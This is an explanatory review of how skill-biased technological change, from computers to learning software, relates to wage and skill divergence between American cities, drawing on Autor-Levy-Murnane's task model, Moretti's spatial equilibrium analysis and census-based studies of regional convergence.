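# Skill-biased technological change and inequality between places, from computers to AI

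## Technology, skill and pay in different places: the terms and the methods

Skill-biased technological change is technological change that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. Economists first used the idea to explain why American college graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' pay even as graduates became more numerous. Many now also use it to explain why large, educated cities in the United States have pulled ahead of the rest in pay and in graduates since about 1980. The technology they usually cite is the computer.

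A computer costs about the same in Phoenix as in San Jose, but computers can still make one place richer than another, partly because places do different work. In *Local Labor Markets*, a survey of how pay and jobs adjust across American cities, Moretti (2010) considers a nationwide rise in the productivity of skilled software workers. Software firms cluster in San Jose, and in this example Phoenix has none, so demand for graduates rises only in San Jose. Some skilled workers then leave Phoenix for San Jose and push up rents there, which leads some less skilled workers to move the other way. The change therefore affects workers and landowners in both cities, although no one in Phoenix has become more productive.

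Much of the research on computers and cities starts from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. It is often cited as "Autor (2003)", though Autor also published a paper alone that year, on temporary work and dismissal law. *The Skill Content* compares industries, occupations and education groups, and the cause in its model is a fall in the price of computing across the whole economy. It contains no regional analysis, which later researchers had to add. The ideal experiment it describes would compare two identical economies that do not trade with each other, where computing becomes cheap in only one. Cities do not fit this design well because they all face the same price for computing and constantly exchange goods and workers.

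### The race between supply and demand

The simplest account of skill-biased change, which economists call the canonical model, has two groups of workers, those with a college education and those without. Employers can substitute one group for the other, but only imperfectly. Let W be college pay divided by non-college pay, S the number of college workers divided by the number of others, and A the productivity of college workers relative to the others. Then

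Δ ln W = ((σ − 1)/σ) × Δ ln A − (1/σ) × Δ ln S

where Δ means "change in" and σ is the elasticity of substitution: when the relative wage of graduates rises by 1 per cent, employers cut their relative employment by about σ per cent. The second term is supply. More graduates means a lower college wage premium, other things equal. The first term is technology, and as long as σ is above 1, a rise in A raises the premium. Whether the premium goes up or down depends on which of the two moves faster.

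Autor and colleagues take 1.4 as the consensus value of σ. Suppose, for example, that the ratio of college to non-college workers grows by 30 log points, or 35 per cent. A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, which is close to 1 per cent for small changes. Supply alone would cut the premium by 30/1.4, or about 21 log points. If the premium instead rises by 6 log points, technology must have pushed it up by about 27. That would require A, graduates' relative productivity, to rise by 96 log points, to 2.6 times its starting level.

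That is a large rise, and nobody observes A directly. Economists infer it from the changes in the premium that supply doesn't explain, so the estimate depends heavily on σ. With a σ of 4, the same changes in supply and the premium imply a rise in A of only 18 log points, about 20 per cent. Economists still disagree about the value of σ. *Wages and Employment*, a re-estimation of the canonical model, found a higher elasticity than earlier work and a much smaller role for skill-biased change in the path of the premium.

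Critics have also long said that "skill-biased technical change" labels the correlation between computers and graduates without explaining what produces it. Changing the value of σ would not resolve this objection. Autor and colleagues accept it and respond with a task model, in which computers replace people in some tasks and make them more productive in others.

For a single city, the formula must also account for migration. A country's supply of graduates changes slowly, mostly through its schools, but a city's can change because people move in, and whether they move depends on pay and rent.

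### Why the gaps last

Moretti reports that workers in the best-paid American metropolitan areas earn more than twice as much per hour as similar workers in the worst-paid. This gap gives workers a reason to move to the best-paid areas and firms a reason to move to the worst-paid, and enough such moves could close it.

Firms stay in expensive cities because their workers produce more there. A company that sells its product nationally would not pay San Jose's wages and land prices unless it got something in return. The evidence Moretti reviews suggests that in many such industries a firm is more productive when it is close to similar firms, especially ones that use similar workers, technologies and suppliers. Economists call these gains agglomeration economies, and are surer that they exist than of what causes them. One possible source is the exchange of ideas. *A Spatial Knowledge Economy*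 (Davis and Dingel 2012) models people who gather in cities to exchange ideas, at some sacrifice to themselves, and from that alone derives a higher skill premium in larger cities. Invention is certainly uneven across cities. Between 1998 and 2002 Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, produced 3,390 patents a year, while the median American city with any patents produced fewer than one.

Spatial equilibrium is the idea that people move until the last person to consider moving no longer gains by it. Rising rents limit how many workers move to a high-wage city. In the standard version, due to Rosen and Roback, workers are identical and perfectly mobile, and land is fixed. When a city becomes more productive in this model, its wages and housing costs rise by the same amount, so its workers end up no better off and landowners take the whole gain.

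Moretti loosens those assumptions. A worker's well-being in a city is the wage, minus the cost of housing, plus the city's amenities, plus a personal attachment to the place (family, say, or having grown up there). There are two cities, a and b, with N workers between them, and productivity in b goes up by Δ, here the size of the gain. Pay in b rises by the full Δ. Housing costs in b rise by

k_b N Δ / (N(k_a + k_b) + 2s)

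where k_a and k_b measure how steeply housing costs climb in each city as people arrive, and s measures how strong attachments are. Put N, k_a and k_b all at 1 and let the gain be worth 4 units of pay. If nobody has any attachment to a place (s = 0), housing costs rise by 2 in b and fall by 2 in a, and workers in both cities are better off by 2. If s is 1, fewer people move. Housing costs then rise by only 1 in b and fall by 1 in a, so workers in b gain 3 and workers in a gain 1. The less willing people are to move, the more of a local boom stays with the workers who were already there.

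The share of the gain that goes to b's landowners depends just as much on housing supply. If b cannot build at all, nobody can move in and its landowners receive the whole gain, as in Rosen and Roback. They receive none of it if b can build without limit, because its rents then never rise.

When the boom raises the productivity of skilled workers only, skilled workers in b get a raise larger than the increase in rent. In the version where the two groups work for separate firms, unskilled workers in b pay the higher rent without getting a raise.

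Decline affects a city differently from growth because houses last. When demand falls, the housing stock cannot shrink quickly, so prices drop instead. Less skilled workers may also be slower to leave, and *Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* gives two possible reasons. Moving may cost them more, in which case they bear most of the losses from the decline. Alternatively, cheaper housing and public transfers may make up for much of their lost wages, giving them less reason to leave.

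### Which gap, and in which dollars

Nominal wages are pay in dollars, and real wages are pay adjusted for local prices, chiefly housing. By Moretti's figures, high-school graduates in 2000 earned $16.50 an hour in a metropolitan area at the 90th percentile and $12.50 in one at the 10th, a gap of 32 per cent. Adjusting for local housing costs shrinks that gap to 17 per cent, and the gap for college graduates from 41 per cent to 22. Firms weigh nominal wages against output, so nominal wages are the better guide to productivity. Real wages are closer to a measure of how well people live, but an imperfect one, because people will accept a lower real wage to live somewhere pleasant.

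The second distinction is between inequality between places and inequality within them. In a simple example, half the workers in one city are graduates, compared with a fifth in another. Graduates earn $30 an hour in both cities and everyone else earns $20, so average pay is $25 in the first city and $22 in the second. If a new technology raises graduates' pay to $40 in both cities, inequality rises within each. Average pay rises to $30 and $24, so the gap between the cities doubles from $3 to $6, although no worker earns more for being in one city than in the other. The gap in average pay can therefore widen because of who lives where, without any change in how a place affects its workers' pay. Studies that compare similar workers across cities try to separate the effect of who lives in a place from the effect of the place itself.

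### Comparing places

A researcher first has to decide what counts as a place. County lines cut through labour markets, and metropolitan areas, as the USDA Economic Research Service points out, leave out 61 per cent of counties, most of them rural. Many studies instead use commuting zones, which group counties by commuting ties and cover the whole country. The current method, described in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, measures the tie between two counties by adding up the commuters in both directions and dividing by the smaller county's workforce. It joins the pair with the strongest tie, treats it as one unit, and repeats the process until the remaining ties are too weak. The cut-off is low, at an average tie of 2.3 per cent, and the agency admits that the original choice had little documented justification. A preliminary 2020 version put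 San Diego in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, nine hours away by car. The number of zones fell from 741 in 1990 to 709 in 2000 and 598 in the USDA Economic Research Service's *2020 Commuting Zones*.

Once the places are defined, the simplest comparison is difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in places where something happened and subtracts the change over the same years in places where it did not. Autor (2003), in *Outsourcing at Will*, studied American states whose courts had begun to limit employers' freedom to dismiss workers, and attributed about a fifth of the growth in temporary-help employment between 1973 and 1995 to those rulings. The method assumes, not always correctly, that without the rulings temporary-help employment would have followed the same trend in both sets of states. Autor also found that temporary work grew substantially faster in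 the states where unions declined least, so a comparison that ignored unions could wrongly attribute some of that growth to the rulings.

The effect of computers on wages is harder to measure, because no outside decision, such as a court ruling, determined which cities got them. Prosperous cities may buy more computers because they are prosperous. Researchers can get around this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that led some cities to adopt more computers but affected wages in no other way. One example is the mix of industries a city had decades earlier. Suppose cities with a high value of the instrument adopted 5 more computers per 100 workers than other cities did, and their wages grew 1 per cent more. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of 0.2 per cent for each extra computer per 100 workers. This estimate is valid only if the instrument affected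 wages solely through computers, which the data cannot fully test. An old industrial mix might also have left a city open to foreign competition, for instance, and the estimate would then combine the effects of computers and competition.

### From places to the nation

Even a flawless comparison of places cannot isolate the effects a technology has on every place alike. Economists call this problem the missing intercept. Such studies in effect fit a line in which the change in a city's wages or jobs equals α plus β times its exposure to the technology. The slope β measures how much more wages or jobs changed in exposed cities than in others. The intercept α combines any effect of the technology that reached every city equally with everything else the cities had in common, including inflation, recessions and federal policy. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman,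 2025) explains that fixed effects, the terms that capture whatever is common to a place or a period, absorb the economy-wide effects.

If exposed cities end up with 3 per cent fewer jobs relative to unexposed ones, they may have lost 3 per cent while the others lost nothing, or lost 1 per cent while the others gained 2 because displaced workers found jobs there. The slope is the same in both cases, but the country lost jobs in the first and may have gained them in the second. In Moretti's two-city example, when workers have no attachments to place, real pay rises by 2 units in both cities, so a study comparing real pay between them would find no effect.

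Some well-known national figures are extrapolated from regional estimates. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over their study period to Chinese imports. The lecture slides *The Missing Intercept Problem* explain that this figure comes from multiplying a regional coefficient by the total rise in import penetration, which is valid only under strong assumptions. The regional coefficient also captures more than the direct effect. Guren, McKay and colleagues (2020) point out that differences between regions include local knock-on effects, such as the restaurant jobs that well-paid programmers support in their own city.

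Estimating a national total requires some theory. Matthes and colleagues offer a statistical method that estimates the common and local effects together. Research on cities more often uses a calibrated model. Researchers write equations for wages, rents, trade and migration in every place, choose parameters so that the model reproduces the data, then change one thing, such as the price of computers, and calculate the effects everywhere. *Commuting, Migration and Local Employment Elasticities* (Monte, Redding and Rossi-Hansberg, 2018) did this with trade, commuting and migration between American localities. It found that local employment responds differently to the same rise in labour demand depending on how open a place is to commuters, so a single β for the whole country averages over rather different places. A calibrated model gives a national total, but the total's accuracy depends on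 the model's equations and parameters. In the two-city example, moving s from 0 to 1 raised the gain to workers in the booming city from 2 units to 3. The value of s has to be estimated, and Moretti notes that credible estimates of how readily workers move in response to local pay, which s governs, are hard to find.

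## The 2003 task model and its test on American jobs

By the early 2000s, economists had found a link between computer use and the employment of graduates in American industries, firms and factories. To explain it, Autor and colleagues broke jobs into tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which ones a machine could do.

Economists had usually measured the skill a job demands by the schooling of the people who hold it. The 2003 study instead distinguished between tasks and skills. As Autor and Price (2013) explain in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, a task is a unit of work that produces something, and a skill is a worker's ability to perform tasks. A secretary's tasks can change a good deal without any change in the secretary's schooling.

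### Which tasks a computer can do

A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as a program. The labels have little to do with how hard a task feels. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write out the rules for either, so both counted as nonroutine. Autor and colleagues took the idea from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a driver's skill, which no schooling in the theory of the car can replace.

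Dividing tasks a second way, into mental and manual, gives four groups:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make people more productive. |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

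Later studies usually call the nonroutine mental tasks "abstract" and the nonroutine manual ones simply "manual".

Machines had been taking over routine manual work since the Industrial Revolution. But the new machinery of the nineteenth century also gave businesses more information to handle, so employers hired many more clerks to do routine mental work. Computers increase the amount of information too, but they can process it themselves, and they took over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Cheap computing also helps people who do abstract work. Lawyers do better research when they can search the literature thoroughly, and managers make better decisions with up-to-date market figures.

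The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. A machine can replace part of a job without copying all of it. Cash machines, for example, took over many of a bank teller's tasks although they cannot make polite conversation. Engineers can also simplify a machine's surroundings instead of improving the machine. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1960 that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility, so machines can often do tasks in a factory that they could not do in a street.

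### What cheaper computing does to wages

Autor and colleagues turn this into a model with one equation for output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital. β is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work, between 0 and 1. Adding C to L_R inside the bracket means a unit of computer capital does exactly the same work as a unit of routine labour. Nonroutine labour is outside the bracket, and each unit of it produces more when there is more routine input, whether from people or machines. The equation leaves out nonroutine manual tasks because the authors expected computers to affect them little.

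Employers can buy as much computer capital as they like at a price ρ, which falls over time. The fall in ρ is the only thing that drives the model. Nobody will pay a person more than ρ for work that a computer does for ρ, so once employers use computers at all, the routine wage w_R equals ρ. The nonroutine wage w_N depends on θ, which is total routine input, L_R + C, divided by nonroutine labour. If employers pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, then

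w_R = (1−β) × θ^(−β)  and  w_N = β × θ^(1−β)

If β is 0.5 and ρ starts at 0.5, then θ is 1 and both wages are 0.5. If ρ then halves to 0.25, the routine wage halves with it. Employers add computers until the last unit of routine input is worth only 0.25, which happens when θ reaches 4. The nonroutine wage has by then doubled to 1, so the ratio of the nonroutine to the routine wage has risen from 1 to 4. For small changes, each 1 per cent fall in ρ raises this ratio by 1/β per cent.

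Workers can do either kind of task and choose the one that pays them more. For example, three people might each be able to produce 1 unit of routine work in a day, or 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 units of nonroutine work respectively. Before the price falls, all three do routine work and earn 0.5. Afterwards, the person least able at nonroutine work keeps doing routine work and earns 0.25. The other two switch to nonroutine work, where one earns 0.4, less than before, and the other earns 0.8, more than before. Anyone who was already doing nonroutine work sees their pay double. The equations do not include college, so the model applies to graduates only under the further assumption that educated workers have a comparative advantage in nonroutine tasks.

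The model also implies that when computers become cheaper, the economy uses more routine input while fewer people supply it. Suppose that before the price falls there are 40 units of nonroutine labour, 30 of routine labour and 10 of computer capital, so θ equals 1. After the price falls, θ is 4, and enough people have switched jobs to cut routine labour to 20 and raise nonroutine labour to 45. Total routine input must then be 4 × 45 = 180, of which computers supply 160. The amount of calculating and record-keeping has more than quadrupled, while the routine labour supplied by people has fallen by a third.

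A single national price gives researchers only one series to test, so Autor and colleagues apply the equation to separate industries, each with its own β. All of them face the same ρ but respond to it differently. If an industry must cut its price by ν per cent to sell 1 per cent more, then at a given nonroutine wage, a 1 per cent fall in ρ raises its demand for routine input by (1 − β(1−ν))/ν per cent. When ν is 0.5, the increase is 1.6 per cent where β is 0.4 and 1.4 per cent where β is 0.6. Industries with a lower β, which start out with more routine work, should therefore buy more computers. Autor and Dorn later applied the same reasoning to local labour markets.

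### Twelve thousand job ratings

To test the model, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to measure the tasks Americans did at work. The US Department of Labor first published the dictionary in 1939 to help employment offices place job-seekers. The department's examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. Autor and colleagues picked five of these ratings, averaged them within about 450 census occupations, and assigned the averages to workers aged 18 to 64 in census and household survey records from 1960 to 1998.

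The ratings have no natural unit, so the authors converted each score into a rank in the 1960 distribution. This sets the 1960 average for every task at 50, and they report later changes in "centiles" of that distribution. An average can change because people move into different occupations or because the occupations themselves change. The records cover moves between occupations for the whole period, but the authors could see changes within occupations only by comparing the Dictionary's 1977 edition with its 1991 revision.

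The Dictionary is a weak foundation. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that it samples service occupations thinly, uses imprecise definitions and omits important skills. In *Work, Jobs, and Occupations*, a critical review of the Dictionary, Miller, Treiman and colleagues (1980) complained that one set of scales was supposed to measure a job's complexity but never defined complexity. They also found that some ratings had correlations of about 0.90 with the social prestige of occupations. Autor and colleagues expected the Dictionary's faults to make their estimates less precise. But if examiners were partly scoring prestige, the problem is more serious, because a measured shift towards "nonroutine" work could partly be a shift towards jobs that examiners respected.

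The ratings also match the model's categories only roughly. Finger dexterity serves as the measure of routine manual work, which fits the Dictionary's example of a worker who attaches hands to watch faces, but surgeons, whose work is not routine, also need dexterity.

Many of the descriptions were also old. Marini and Preston report in *Employer Validation of Changing Classifications in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles* that over 80 per cent of the dictionary's 12,761 job titles were last updated in 1977. This is less of a problem for the 2003 study than it might seem, because the occupations that examiners revisited before the 1991 edition covered 73 per cent of the employment in the study's data. Autor and colleagues assumed that the rest had not changed. Examiners chose which occupations to revisit partly because they expected changes in them, so the revised occupations are not a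 random sample.

### Did routine industries buy more computers?

The first test compares 140 industries. For each one, Autor and colleagues calculated the share of routine tasks in its total task input in 1960, when hardly any workplace had a computer. They then ranked the industries by the percentage of workers who used a computer on the job in 1997, and fitted a line:

computer adoption rank = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine task share in 1960

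The coefficient of 1.85 has a standard error of 0.48, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two industries whose routine shares differed by 10 percentage points in 1960 would be about 19 percentile points apart in the 1997 ranking, equivalent to a gap of about 13 percentage points in computer use. But the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in rank, so the equation leaves most of the differences in computer adoption between industries unexplained.

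### How the tasks changed

Between 1970 and 1998, Americans moved from routine work to abstract work, as the model implies. The table shows the changes in centiles that Autor and colleagues found for those years, then those that Autor and Price found for 2000 to 2009.

| Task | Rating used to measure it | 1970–1998 | 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 | −0.3 |
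| Abstract: interactive | Direction, control and planning | +11.5 | +0.3 |
| Routine mental | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 | −3.1 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | −4.9 | +0.6 |

Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s before they declined. Most of the decline took place within industries. In the 1990s routine mental work fell at a rate of 4.9 centiles a decade, of which 3.6 came from changes within industries and the rest from some industries growing at the expense of others.

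The industries that computerized fastest changed the most. In the 1990s, if one industry's computer use grew by 10 percentage points more per decade than another's, its analytic work rose by about 1.2 centiles more. By the same estimate, analytic work would have risen by 0.1 centiles in an industry with no growth in computer use, compared with an average rise of 2.5. Spending on other kinds of capital predicted little of the change, which is evidence against the idea that any new equipment would have had the same effect.

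Autor and colleagues ran the same comparison for the 1960s, when computers should not have mattered much, and found no significant relationships. This offers limited reassurance for analytic tasks, where the coefficient was 7.5 in the 1960s and 9.1 in the 1970s, with standard errors of about 5 and 4, so the two estimates are barely distinguishable. The contrast is sharper for routine manual work, where the coefficient was positive in the 1960s and negative in every later decade. They acknowledge that the results also depend on the choice of ratings. When they replaced each rating with a composite of four related ones, the general pattern survived, but the link with routine mental work was significant only in the 1990s, and the link with interactive work already existed in the 1960s. They also cite a 2003 study by Spitz that used much more detailed German records of workplace tasks and found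 the pattern the model predicts.

More Americans had been to college and many more women had jobs, but these changes in the workforce do not seem to fully explain the changes in tasks. Women's work changed more than men's. According to Autor and Price, women's routine mental input fell from 56.6 centiles in 1980 to 36.9 in 2009, while men's fell from 46.9 to 40.3. But Autor and colleagues found similar links between computers and task changes for both sexes. They also found task changes among workers with the same education. Of the growth in interactive work between 1980 and 1998 that they could attribute to computerization, 78 per cent took place within education groups. The figure for analytic work was only 24 per cent, so the hiring of better-educated people explains most of that growth. The evidence is clearest for people with a high-school diploma or some college. For college graduates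 and high-school dropouts, none of the estimates was statistically significant.

The work done within occupations also changed. In 1976 the Department of Labor's careers handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared the two editions of the Dictionary and found that routine mental work fell most in the occupations where computer use grew fastest. The result changed little when they controlled for changes in the workers' education and sex. They found no such link for routine manual work.

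### Sixty per cent of what?

In the canonical model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.4, demand for college labour relative to other labour grew by about 3.9 log points a year between 1970 and 1998. To work out how much of this growth could be explained by the task shifts they attributed to computers, Autor and colleagues estimated how the share of graduates in an industry or occupation varies with its mix of tasks. They then used these estimates to convert the task shifts into extra demand for graduates.

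In the published abstract, Autor and colleagues write that the model can explain 60 per cent of the demand shift from 1970 to 1998. Their detailed results support that figure only for 1980 to 1998, when they attribute 60 to 90 per cent of the shift to computers, depending on the elasticity. For 1970 to 1998 they attribute 20 to 25 per cent, though this estimate leaves out changes within occupations, which they could not measure from the Dictionary before 1977. In their 2001 working paper, they had estimated 30 to 40 per cent for the same period.

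The 60 per cent also depends heavily on changes within occupations. Between 1980 and 1998 demand for graduates grew by 3.8 log points a year, of which the calculation attributes 2.3 to computers. Of that 2.3, 0.9 comes from changes within occupations, and without it the share falls from 60 per cent to about 36. Yet the changes that examiners recorded within occupations imply a very slight fall in demand for graduates. The two results are compatible if computers pushed demand up while something else pushed it down by about as much. But the estimate of the upward push comes from comparing occupations that computerized quickly with others that did so slowly, so it has the same missing intercept problem as comparisons between cities.

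The calculation also treats the spread of computers as an outside cause, although the authors believe that firms decide on computers and tasks together. They call the exercise illustrative. It gives good reason to think that computers account for a substantial part of the rise in demand for graduates, but it is not precise enough to show whether that part is a third or two thirds.

### The objection from timing

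Card and DiNardo (2002) challenged the broader claim that technology had widened American pay gaps. They argued that inequality rose in a single episode in the early 1980s and levelled off by the middle of the decade, and that it rose mainly because the minimum wage fell after inflation. Computers kept spreading through the 1990s, so anyone who blames them has to explain why inequality stopped rising.

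Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, replied that inequality had kept growing in the upper half of the wage scale. Among men, the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew by about 1 log point a year from 1980 to 2005, almost without a break. This accounts for about 80 per cent of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The minimum wage is unlikely to have caused this growth in the upper half. The lower half fits Card and DiNardo's description better, since the gap there rose sharply in the early 1980s and then held steady or narrowed. Autor, Katz and Kearney agree that the minimum wage contributed to that rise.

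They also concede that demand for college graduates grew more slowly from the early 1990s, which they call puzzling. The 2003 study also estimates that growth in demand for graduates slowed, from 4.7 log points a year in the 1980s to 2.8 in the 1990s, while the part that measured task shifts could explain rose slightly, from 1.3 to 1.4. The model explains a larger share of the growth in the 1990s mainly because total growth was smaller.

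Autor, Katz and Kearney suggest that polarization may resolve the puzzle. In the 1990s employment grew in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrank in the middle. If computers replace workers who do routine tasks, who tend to be in the middle, help those who do abstract tasks at the top, and have little effect on manual workers at the bottom, pay inequality can keep growing in the upper half while it stabilizes in the lower half. The older idea that technology simply favours more educated workers does not predict this.

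The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that economists turned to tasks because the older account did not fit the 1990s and 2000s. This implies that the theory was adjusted to match the facts, a criticism that is partly fair. The 2003 table included manual work and listed it as work that computers would affect little. But the equations left manual work out, and its share of employment fell throughout the study period.

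The years after 1998 are a better test of the model, because Autor and colleagues could not have fitted it to data from those years. Routine work kept declining, and nonroutine manual work stopped falling and rose slightly, which Autor and Price count as a success for the model. Abstract work stopped growing after 2000, which they had not expected and do not explain. They also note that employers can send routine work to lower-paid workers abroad, so its decline alone does not prove that computers were responsible. For the earlier period, Autor and colleagues had controlled for each industry's imports and exports and still found the same pattern.

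### Programs that learn

All of these predictions assume that a computer needs explicit instructions. Autor and colleagues treated this as a limit of the technology of their time, writing that nonroutine mental tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that language programs could turn simple sentences into database queries but had trouble with idioms, metaphors and bad grammar. They wrote in a footnote that neural networks, software that recognizes patterns, were still under development and had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their example was speech recognition, which could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

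A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to write down the rules, so it could take over legal writing or medical diagnosis even though people still could not explain how they do either. Both tasks would remain nonroutine under the 2003 definition. If the program did take them over, computer capital would be added to L_N as well as to L_R in the model's equation, and cheaper computing could lower the nonroutine wage instead of raising it.

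## Census records: how wages and graduates diverged between cities after 1980

From 1940 to 1980, pay in poorer American cities caught up with pay in richer ones at about 1.4 per cent a year. From 1980 to 2010 the rate was about zero. Both estimates come from *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Regional Convergence* (Giannone, 2017).

The rate is the slope of a line that relates a city's yearly wage growth to its starting wage. If one city's pay was 20 log points below another's in 1940, then at a rate of 1.4 per cent a year its pay would grow 0.28 points a year faster, and by 1980 it would be about 9 points behind. If the rate then fell to zero, the gap would still be about 9 points in 2010.

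The break in 1980 is less clean than this pair of numbers makes it look. In slides on the same research, Giannone (2018) reports each rate in two ways, apparently with and without weighting cities by population:

| Yearly rate of catching up | 1940–80 | 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cities count for more | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Every city counts equally | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The 1.4 and zero figures come from different rows, so they aren't directly comparable. Within the same row, convergence either stopped or slowed by about 40 per cent, depending on whether small cities have the same weight as New York.

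Kemeny and Storper's *Superstar Cities and Left-Behind Places* (2020) uses a Gini coefficient to measure differences in average hourly pay between 722 commuting zones. The coefficient is zero when every zone has the same average and rises towards one as the averages move apart. It fell by 49 per cent between 1940 and 1980 and rose by 51 per cent between 1980 and 2017. Because the rise started from a much lower level, it reversed only roughly half of the earlier fall, leaving the coefficient at about 77 per cent of its 1940 value. When Kemeny and Storper count every commuting zone equally, the gaps stop shrinking in 1980 but do not grow, which implies that large metropolitan areas account for much of the divergence.

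Most of the increase came in the 1980s, when the coefficient rose by 32.5 per cent. It then rose by 7.8 per cent in the 1990s, 0.6 per cent in the 2000s and 6.7 per cent from 2010 to 2017. Card and DiNardo's objection about timing therefore applies to places too, since computers kept spreading in the decades when these gaps grew slowly.

Kemeny and Storper attribute about 31 points of the 51-point rise to places overtaking one another and about 21 to faster growth in places that were already rich in 1980. Overtaking had been much less common before then. Several explanations fit these facts, including Giannone's, which relies mainly on skill-biased technology, and one in which building restrictions keep poorer workers out of rich cities.

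### Before 1940

The years from 1940 to 1980, when pay converged, may be a poor guide to what is normal. Kemeny and Storper argue that American regions had already diverged once, after the 1860s, when electricity and large factories transformed manufacturing. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so they rely on county records of manufacturing. They treat factory workers, who earned 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as farm workers from 1890 to 1945, as the counterparts of today's graduates. Factory jobs, capital and output became more concentrated in certain counties after 1860 and remained so until about 1940. Factory jobs then spread out during the decades when pay converged.

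This is good evidence that well-paid work clustered in the late nineteenth century, but weaker evidence that average pay diverged, since nobody has comparable wage data for places without factories. If Kemeny and Storper are right, 1980 began the second of two episodes of divergence rather than interrupting a steady national movement towards equal pay. In their theory, new technology concentrates skilled work at first and disperses it as the technology matures. Explanations that rely only on American causes also face a difficulty, because researchers have found similar turns from convergence to divergence in Sweden, Spain and Mexico, and in the European Union as a whole.

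### Graduates moved towards other graduates

Berry and Glaeser (2005), in *The Divergence of Human Capital Levels across Cities*, found that the share of adults with degrees grew fastest in the cities that already had the most graduates. They proposed that entrepreneurs tend to innovate near where they live, and in ways that suit people with skills like their own. A city with many educated entrepreneurs therefore creates more jobs for graduates. More graduates then move there, and some start firms.

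Kemeny and Storper find the same pattern across commuting zones between 1980 and 2017. They find no clear sign of it between 1940 and 1980, when a place's initial share of graduates was only weakly related to how fast that share grew.

*Spatial Sorting and Inequality* (Diamond and Gaubert 2022) measures how far this separated graduates from other workers. Its measure is the graduate share in the average graduate's commuting zone minus the share in the average non-graduate's. The difference was 1.9 percentage points in 1980, 3.1 in 2000 and 3.9 in 2017. For comparison, it would be about 10 points if half the workers in one city and a fifth in another of the same size were graduates. The measure tends to rise when the graduate share grows nationally, which explains some of the increase. With the national share held at its 1980 level, the difference reaches 2.6 points in 2000 and 2.9 in 2017,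 so about half of the increase comes from changes in where people live.

The college wage premium also became linked to where graduates lived. In 1980 it was no higher in the average graduate's commuting zone than in the average non-graduate's, but it was 0.9 points higher by 2000 and 2.4 points higher by 2017. The premium rose with city size too. Kemeny and Storper compared pay at the 90th percentile with median pay in each commuting zone. In 1980 larger places were no more unequal by this measure than smaller ones, and richer places were more equal than poorer ones. By 2017 the most unequal places tended to be both large and rich.

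Abel and Deitz (2019), in *Why Are Some Places So Much More Unequal Than Others?*, found a similar reversal in about 200 metropolitan areas, measuring inequality as pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. Gadsden, Alabama, and Pueblo, Colorado, were among the four most unequal areas in 1980. In 2015 San Jose, Houston, New York and San Francisco were all in the top ten. Inequality rose in San Francisco because pay grew much faster at the top. After inflation, it had risen by about 20 per cent at the 10th percentile, 50 per cent at the median and 120 per cent at the 95th. Inequality also rose in Detroit, but mostly because pay in the middle and at the bottom did not grow. At least half of all workers there were in the part of the wage scale with no growth.

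Big cities may pay graduates more partly because they attract abler graduates. Diamond and Gaubert describe work by Card and colleagues (2021), who followed American workers as they moved and estimated that differences in ability account for 53 per cent of the variation in graduates' pay between commuting zones, and 33 per cent for other workers. These differences seem to explain all of the extra college premium in large cities. But the data begin in 2010, so they cannot be used to tell whether the premium grew with city size for the same reason. In Spanish records, by contrast, workers' initial ability explains almost none of the pay gap between cities, and faster learning in big cities explains about half of it.

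Adjusting for ability can even reverse the trend. In a review of research on city size and pay, Goff (2026) cites one study that did not adjust for who lives in cities and found that the urban wage premium rose from 20–25 per cent in 1980 to above 35 per cent in 2010. Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023) did adjust for this and found that the premium fell from 16.2 per cent in 1950 to around 5 per cent in 2010. However, they compare urban areas with rural ones, not large cities with small ones, and start from a different year.

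### Workers without degrees

After 1980, wages stopped converging between cities for graduates but not for other workers. In Giannone's slides, the rate of convergence among graduates fell from 1.4 per cent a year before 1980 to about zero afterwards, while among other workers it rose from 1.2 to 1.7 per cent. Kemeny and Storper likewise find that the gaps between places in non-graduates' pay narrowed in every decade since 1940 except the 1980s.

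Part of the narrowing came from falling wages for non-graduates in the cities that had paid them most, so it was not entirely good news for them. According to Diamond and Gaubert's summary of Autor's *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019), densely populated places in 1980 paid more than sparsely populated ones for both middle-skill and high-skill work. The advantage for middle-skill work has since almost vanished, while the advantage for high-skill work has grown. According to Goff, the big-city wage advantage for workers without degrees fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015.

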